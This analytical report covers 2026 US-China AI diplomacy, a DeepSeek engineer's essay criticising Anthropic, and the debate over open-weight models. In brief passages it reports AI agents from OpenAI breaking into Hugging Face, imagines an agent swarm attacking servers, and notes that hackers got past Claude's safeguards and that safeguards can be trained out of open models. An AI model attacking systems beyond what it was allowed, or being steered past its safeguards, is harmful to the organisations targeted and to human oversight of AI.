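Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI and were planning to discuss the risks of frontier models in mid-September. By 14 September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). It is unclear what officials settled in the preparatory talks.

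The main known result for AI was the hotline for reporting incidents. The White House announced it around Xi's state visit and gave some encouragement to further cooperation. It is a modest but useful step. If a swarm like OpenAI's attacked servers in China, Beijing would urgently need to know whether the attack was an accident or an American operation. The hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, open its laboratories or change its policy on chips.

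There is little sign that the essay influenced any of this. The dialogue was already four months old when Amodei published, and Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. The essay may have helped move AI up the agenda, but Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face attack and a similar warning from OpenAI's chief scientist may have too, and nobody outside the two governments can separate their effects. Amodei claimed no credit for the hotline. He saw more of his own plan in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a domestic document that recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's acceptance of evaluators.

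Amodei's essay did no visible harm to the talks. Guo had warned that confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI, but ten days later Xi was in Washington and the two governments had their hotline. Beijing seems to have treated the essay as a nuisance and not let it interfere with the summit.

At the Hong Kong forum in December, Chinese experts still rejected a slowdown. In his November essay, Amodei had called for American laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but described a pause as infeasible and undesirable. By 7 December he was willing to support a pause if it was global and verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He still opposed a delay by the United States alone.

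## A DeepSeek researcher's post and Chinese engineers' distrust of Anthropic

Just after midnight on 14 September 2026, while Chinese readers were still discussing Amodei's call for a slowdown, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu published an essay on his personal WeChat account. (Some reports give the date as 13 September, which it still was in the United States.) The essay, whose title means "I have to bury my talent in yesterday", is mostly about losing work he loved to AI. Near the end, Liu wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The essay had well over 100,000 views within two days and reached the top of Zhihu's list of popular questions.

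### A farewell to writing code by hand

Liu captained Peking University's supercomputing team, according to the team's page, PKUSC's *Liu Shengyu*. He is 23, and his colleagues call him the "kernel immortal". Zheng (郑, 2026) reports in a Hangzhou newspaper article, *DeepSeek的“算子仙人”决定和自己的手艺说再见*, that Liu turned down doctoral places at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, giving the low pay as his first reason, and joined DeepSeek in April 2025.

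Liu had just written the main attention kernel for DeepSeek V4.1. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's calculations on a graphics chip, and this one computes how much weight the model gives to each earlier part of a text. Faster kernels make a model cheaper to train and quicker to answer. Wallstreetcn reprinted his essay in Long (龙), *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》*. Liu wrote that a year earlier AI could only look up documents and find bugs for him, but now it could read low-level chip code, measure how long each instruction stalled, and improve a kernel on its own. He expected its kernels to match or surpass his within six months to a year.

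Liu did not expect to lose his job, but he thought he would have to become a "mecha pilot", directing AI agents that write the kernels. He compared himself to a master knitter who enjoys the work until someone invents a knitting machine. The knitter can use the machine better than anyone else but no longer enjoys the work.

He also knew that each improvement he made would speed up the training of the models that would replace him. He kept going partly because the work was as much fun as a video game, and partly because he thought slacking off, or even sabotaging a training run, would achieve nothing, since other companies would overtake him anyway. In Zhang's translation, he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

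Amodei reasons in much the same way when he says that democracies cannot stop alone, but he and Liu fear different things. Liu wrote about the end of a craft, and about students who let AI do their coursework and never learn to design a system. He mentioned self-improving AI only in passing and did not discuss loss of control.

### Communism or Cyberpunk 2077

At the end of the essay, Liu described two extremes towards which AI might push society. In one, which he called communism, production grows enormously and ordinary people live much better. The other is the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which giant corporations run a city and keep their own armies. In this scenario, a few technology companies control most resources, and a tiny minority uses the best AI while everyone else has weak versions. People need the best AI to rise in society, but only those who have already risen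 can get it.

Liu concluded that the most advanced AI should be open, cheap and available to everyone. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so, and said he had stayed at DeepSeek because its open models might pull the world back a little from 2077.

His fear had some basis, since Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos resembled his second extreme, whatever the safety reasons for it. Open weights protect against this. Once DeepSeek has published a model, other companies can run it and compete, so DeepSeek cannot raise the price for everyone or cut off a whole country.

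But publishing a model's weights does not give people the chips to run it. A student who downloads a frontier model still has to rent machines in a data centre, while a rich company can run thousands of copies. Liu's plan also depends on DeepSeek continuing to publish its best work, and DeepSeek is also a company that could decide to keep its next model private.

Liu's ideals also suit his employer. DoNews' *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a column from the business publication Zimubang, observed that they perfectly fit a business that uses open models to compete with closed ones and low prices to fight monopoly. Chinese commentators usually make the same charge against Anthropic. It refutes Liu no more than it refutes Amodei, and a 23-year-old who chose DeepSeek over a doctorate may well believe what he wrote.

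### The comparison with Hitler

Liu wrote that, "to put it dramatically", Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". Zhang called it abhorrent to compare anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity to Hitler, and pointed out that Amodei's mother is Jewish. Zhang thought Liu probably saw the comparison as a fair answer to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system.

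Amodei had compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so Liu was not the first to bring up nuclear weapons. But Amodei was criticizing a government that has locked up very large numbers of Uyghurs. Liu gave no example of anything Anthropic had done that would justify his comparison, and admitted he was exaggerating.

The analogy also fits his conclusion badly. The Allies kept the design of the atomic bomb secret during the war against Hitler. If advanced AI is as dangerous as that bomb, giving it to everyone would be a strange remedy.

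Liu also did not explain why he distrusted Anthropic more than OpenAI. His reason may have been Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers or its refusal to release open-weight models, but the essay does not mention either of these, or China, chips or export controls.

### What the Chinese press did with it

According to Zhang, Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned financial outlet Yicai all covered Liu sympathetically. Several outlets, however, played down his attack on Anthropic. *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026), from Yicai's English service, Yicai Global, does not mention the company. East Money's (东方财富网) *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议 回应称不代表公司立场* (2026) mentions his distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI but omits the line about Hitler. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026) replaces Anthropic with "some foreign AI companies"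 and Hitler with "extremist forces", although it ends with an image of the full text.

These editors were probably being careful about Hitler and nuclear weapons, not about Anthropic, or found the comparison embarrassing. Wallstreetcn printed the comparison with asterisks in the words for "Hitler" and "atomic bomb", a common way to get past keyword filters. Its reprint lacks a remark in Zhang's translation, where Liu stopped describing communism because he was "worried this won't clear the censors". Either an editor removed the remark or Liu did so himself after posting.

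Other writers presented the essay as more hostile than it was. *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), from Guancha's column Xinzhi Observatory and carried by NetEase (网易), quoted a comment that Chinese models had begun to strike back at Anthropic, through an engineer rather than a public relations department. The DoNews column presented the essay as an attack on the new American consensus about slowing down, and said that a slowdown protects the leader but is suicide for anyone trying to catch up. Liu's essay did not mention a slowdown or name Amodei.

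Xinzhi Observatory also gave a more practical reason for preferring open models. It cited reporting by the American site The Information that Nvidia and Palantir, which makes data software for governments and companies, had restricted their use of Claude. Anthropic had begun keeping users' requests and answers for 30 days, and for up to two years after a safety alert, to recognise attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman was running only open models, on machines disconnected from the internet, for its most important research and programming. American defence companies share some of Liu's admirers' worries about closed models. Nvidia also makes its own open models, so it has something to gain from the argument for open models.

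On 15 September, Liu wrote a second post saying that readers had missed his point. He said he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, not to express anxiety about unemployment or stress how open DeepSeek was and how unlikeable Anthropic was. East Money reported that he called the paragraph about Anthropic his personal opinion and not the position of any company he worked for, but he is not reported to have withdrawn it.

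DeepSeek said nothing in his support but, according to Zhang, had not asked him to take the essay down. It was still online on 18 September. DeepSeek would probably have promoted the essay if it wanted a fight with Anthropic, and could easily have spoken to him if it strongly objected. Beyond that, one can infer very little from its silence about what its managers think.

### Zhang's explanation

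Zhang used the episode to explain why Chinese distrust of Anthropic had grown. Political analysts in Beijing read many of the same papers and newsletters as their American counterparts, but they look for signs of a coordinated plot against China, a habit Zhang traced to the Maoist decades. They often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans quarrel with one another. Engineers, by contrast, grew up in an international field and until recently thought they shared Americans' technological hopes and business sense. They are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

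The analysts' description fits much of the official commentary, which attributed Anthropic's policies to profit or containment. It does not fit two of the most prominent critics. Yuyuan Tantian argued that Amodei was dangerous because he believed in his mission, and Hu Xijin accepted that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risks of AI. A Chinese writer can recognise Amodei's sincerity and still see chip controls as containment, since they hold China back whatever the motive behind them.

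There is less evidence for Zhang's conclusion that Chinese engineers were starting to think the American AI community was "motivated by nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology". Liu's complaint was about closed and expensive AI, and an engineer in any country could have made it. Zhang found the comments on Zhihu, the social media site Xiaohongshu and Liu's own blog "overwhelmingly supportive". Some commenters praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision or called Amodei's warnings alarmist, while others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". But none of those Zhang quoted accused Anthropic of hating China.

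People who finish a DeepSeek engineer's essay and comment on it are also likely to admire DeepSeek. Many of them probably came to read about losing one's work to AI, which affects far more programmers than Anthropic's policies do. So the size of the audience does not show how many readers shared Liu's opinion of Anthropic. The conversation in Seoul in which Zhang explained Amodei's views to a baffled Chinese attendee is also weak evidence that Chinese engineers distrust Anthropic, because the attendee was not an engineer.

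Zhang's explanation is still plausible because the anger has a history. Chinese practitioners had already taken offence at Amodei's essay on DeepSeek in January 2025, and the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic later that year partly because of its language about China. The tone may also have become harsher. In early 2025, many members of the WeChat groups described by Geopolitechs thought Amodei was small-minded but not entirely wrong, a much milder judgement than "barely human". But people usually write more carefully in private professional groups than on a public site, which may explain some of the difference.

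### Disagreement and continued use of Claude

It is hard to find a named engineer in China who publicly defended Anthropic against Liu. The DoNews column mentions people who were willing to believe that the American laboratories had seen something alarming but could not say what it was. Hu had met people in Chinese technology circles who supported Amodei's plan. Neither writer named these people. An engineer at a Chinese company would have little to gain from publicly defending Anthropic, because Anthropic wants to cut off the company's supply of chips.

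In July, two months before Liu's essay, however, programmers at several large Chinese technology companies were still finding ways to use Claude. No comparable reports cover the period since September, so it is unclear whether the anger has changed anyone's habits.

Many Chinese engineers seem to think highly of Anthropic's work but badly of its politics. Their use of its products counts against the idea that they have rejected American AI, but it doesn't prove that they trust the company. People often use products from companies they dislike, and having to buy the best tool in one's profession secretly is a good reason to resent its maker.

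### Two fears of concentrated power

Liu and Amodei both fear that a small group will control the most powerful AI and use it to put itself permanently above everyone else. Liu worries about American companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that his main concern is authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States and using it for "permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people. Each trusts his own organisation more than its rivals and believes the other's side must not be the first to build the most powerful AI.

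Amodei takes more account of Liu's fear than Liu does of Amodei's. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* lists AI companies, including Anthropic, among the actors who might seize power, and he has since invited outside evaluators into Anthropic. Liu did not discuss what the Chinese government might do with advanced AI, or whether it could order DeepSeek to stop publishing its models. His joke about the censors suggests that he avoided these subjects because of censorship, so his silence is not evidence that he trusts the government.

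Governments are more dangerous than companies in one respect, because they have police and armies. Anthropic can close a user's account but cannot put anyone in prison. That difference could shrink if AI makes companies much more powerful, or if a government uses a company's AI for its own purposes, as the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude.

Open weights would address Liu's fear more than Amodei's. If a hospital can run a good model itself, no company has complete power over it. But the police in Xinjiang can download the same model, and a government with enough chips could train a stronger one and never publish it. Amodei wrote that it was "irrelevant" to his main concern whether an authoritarian government's models had open weights.

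### The safety objection to open release

Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be open, and the safety objection to openness is strongest for those models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. It can't do this with copies that others have downloaded, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of them. CBS News named both weaknesses in a 2026 headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

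For most models this is an acceptable trade-off. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. The trade-off is harder to accept for a model like Mythos. If Anthropic had published its weights in April, Chinese banks and hospitals could have searched their own software for security holes, as Liu would presumably have wanted. But criminals could have searched the same software on the same day, and they need to find only one unrepaired hole. Amodei worries about the same imbalance between attackers and defenders with engineered viruses.

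Defenders of open models can reply that closed ones are not safe either. Anthropic says Chinese state hackers used Claude despite its safeguards, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI. Open weights also let independent researchers study how a model works and look for faults that its maker has missed or concealed. These are good reasons to distrust a company's assurances, but nobody can withdraw published weights after an accident, the way a company can withdraw a closed model.

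Openness also makes the arms race that Liu dislikes harder to slow. When DeepSeek publishes a model and explains how it works, every competitor, including Anthropic, can use the methods, and a company with more chips may gain more from them than DeepSeek does.

One compromise would be to publish the weights of powerful models only after testers had checked them for dangerous capabilities and defenders had time to prepare. Amodei supports rigorous tests before release, and Liu's essay contains nothing against them. But someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough, and for DeepSeek that would probably be a Chinese regulator. The government that Amodei fears most would then have formal power to decide which weights Liu and his colleagues could publish.
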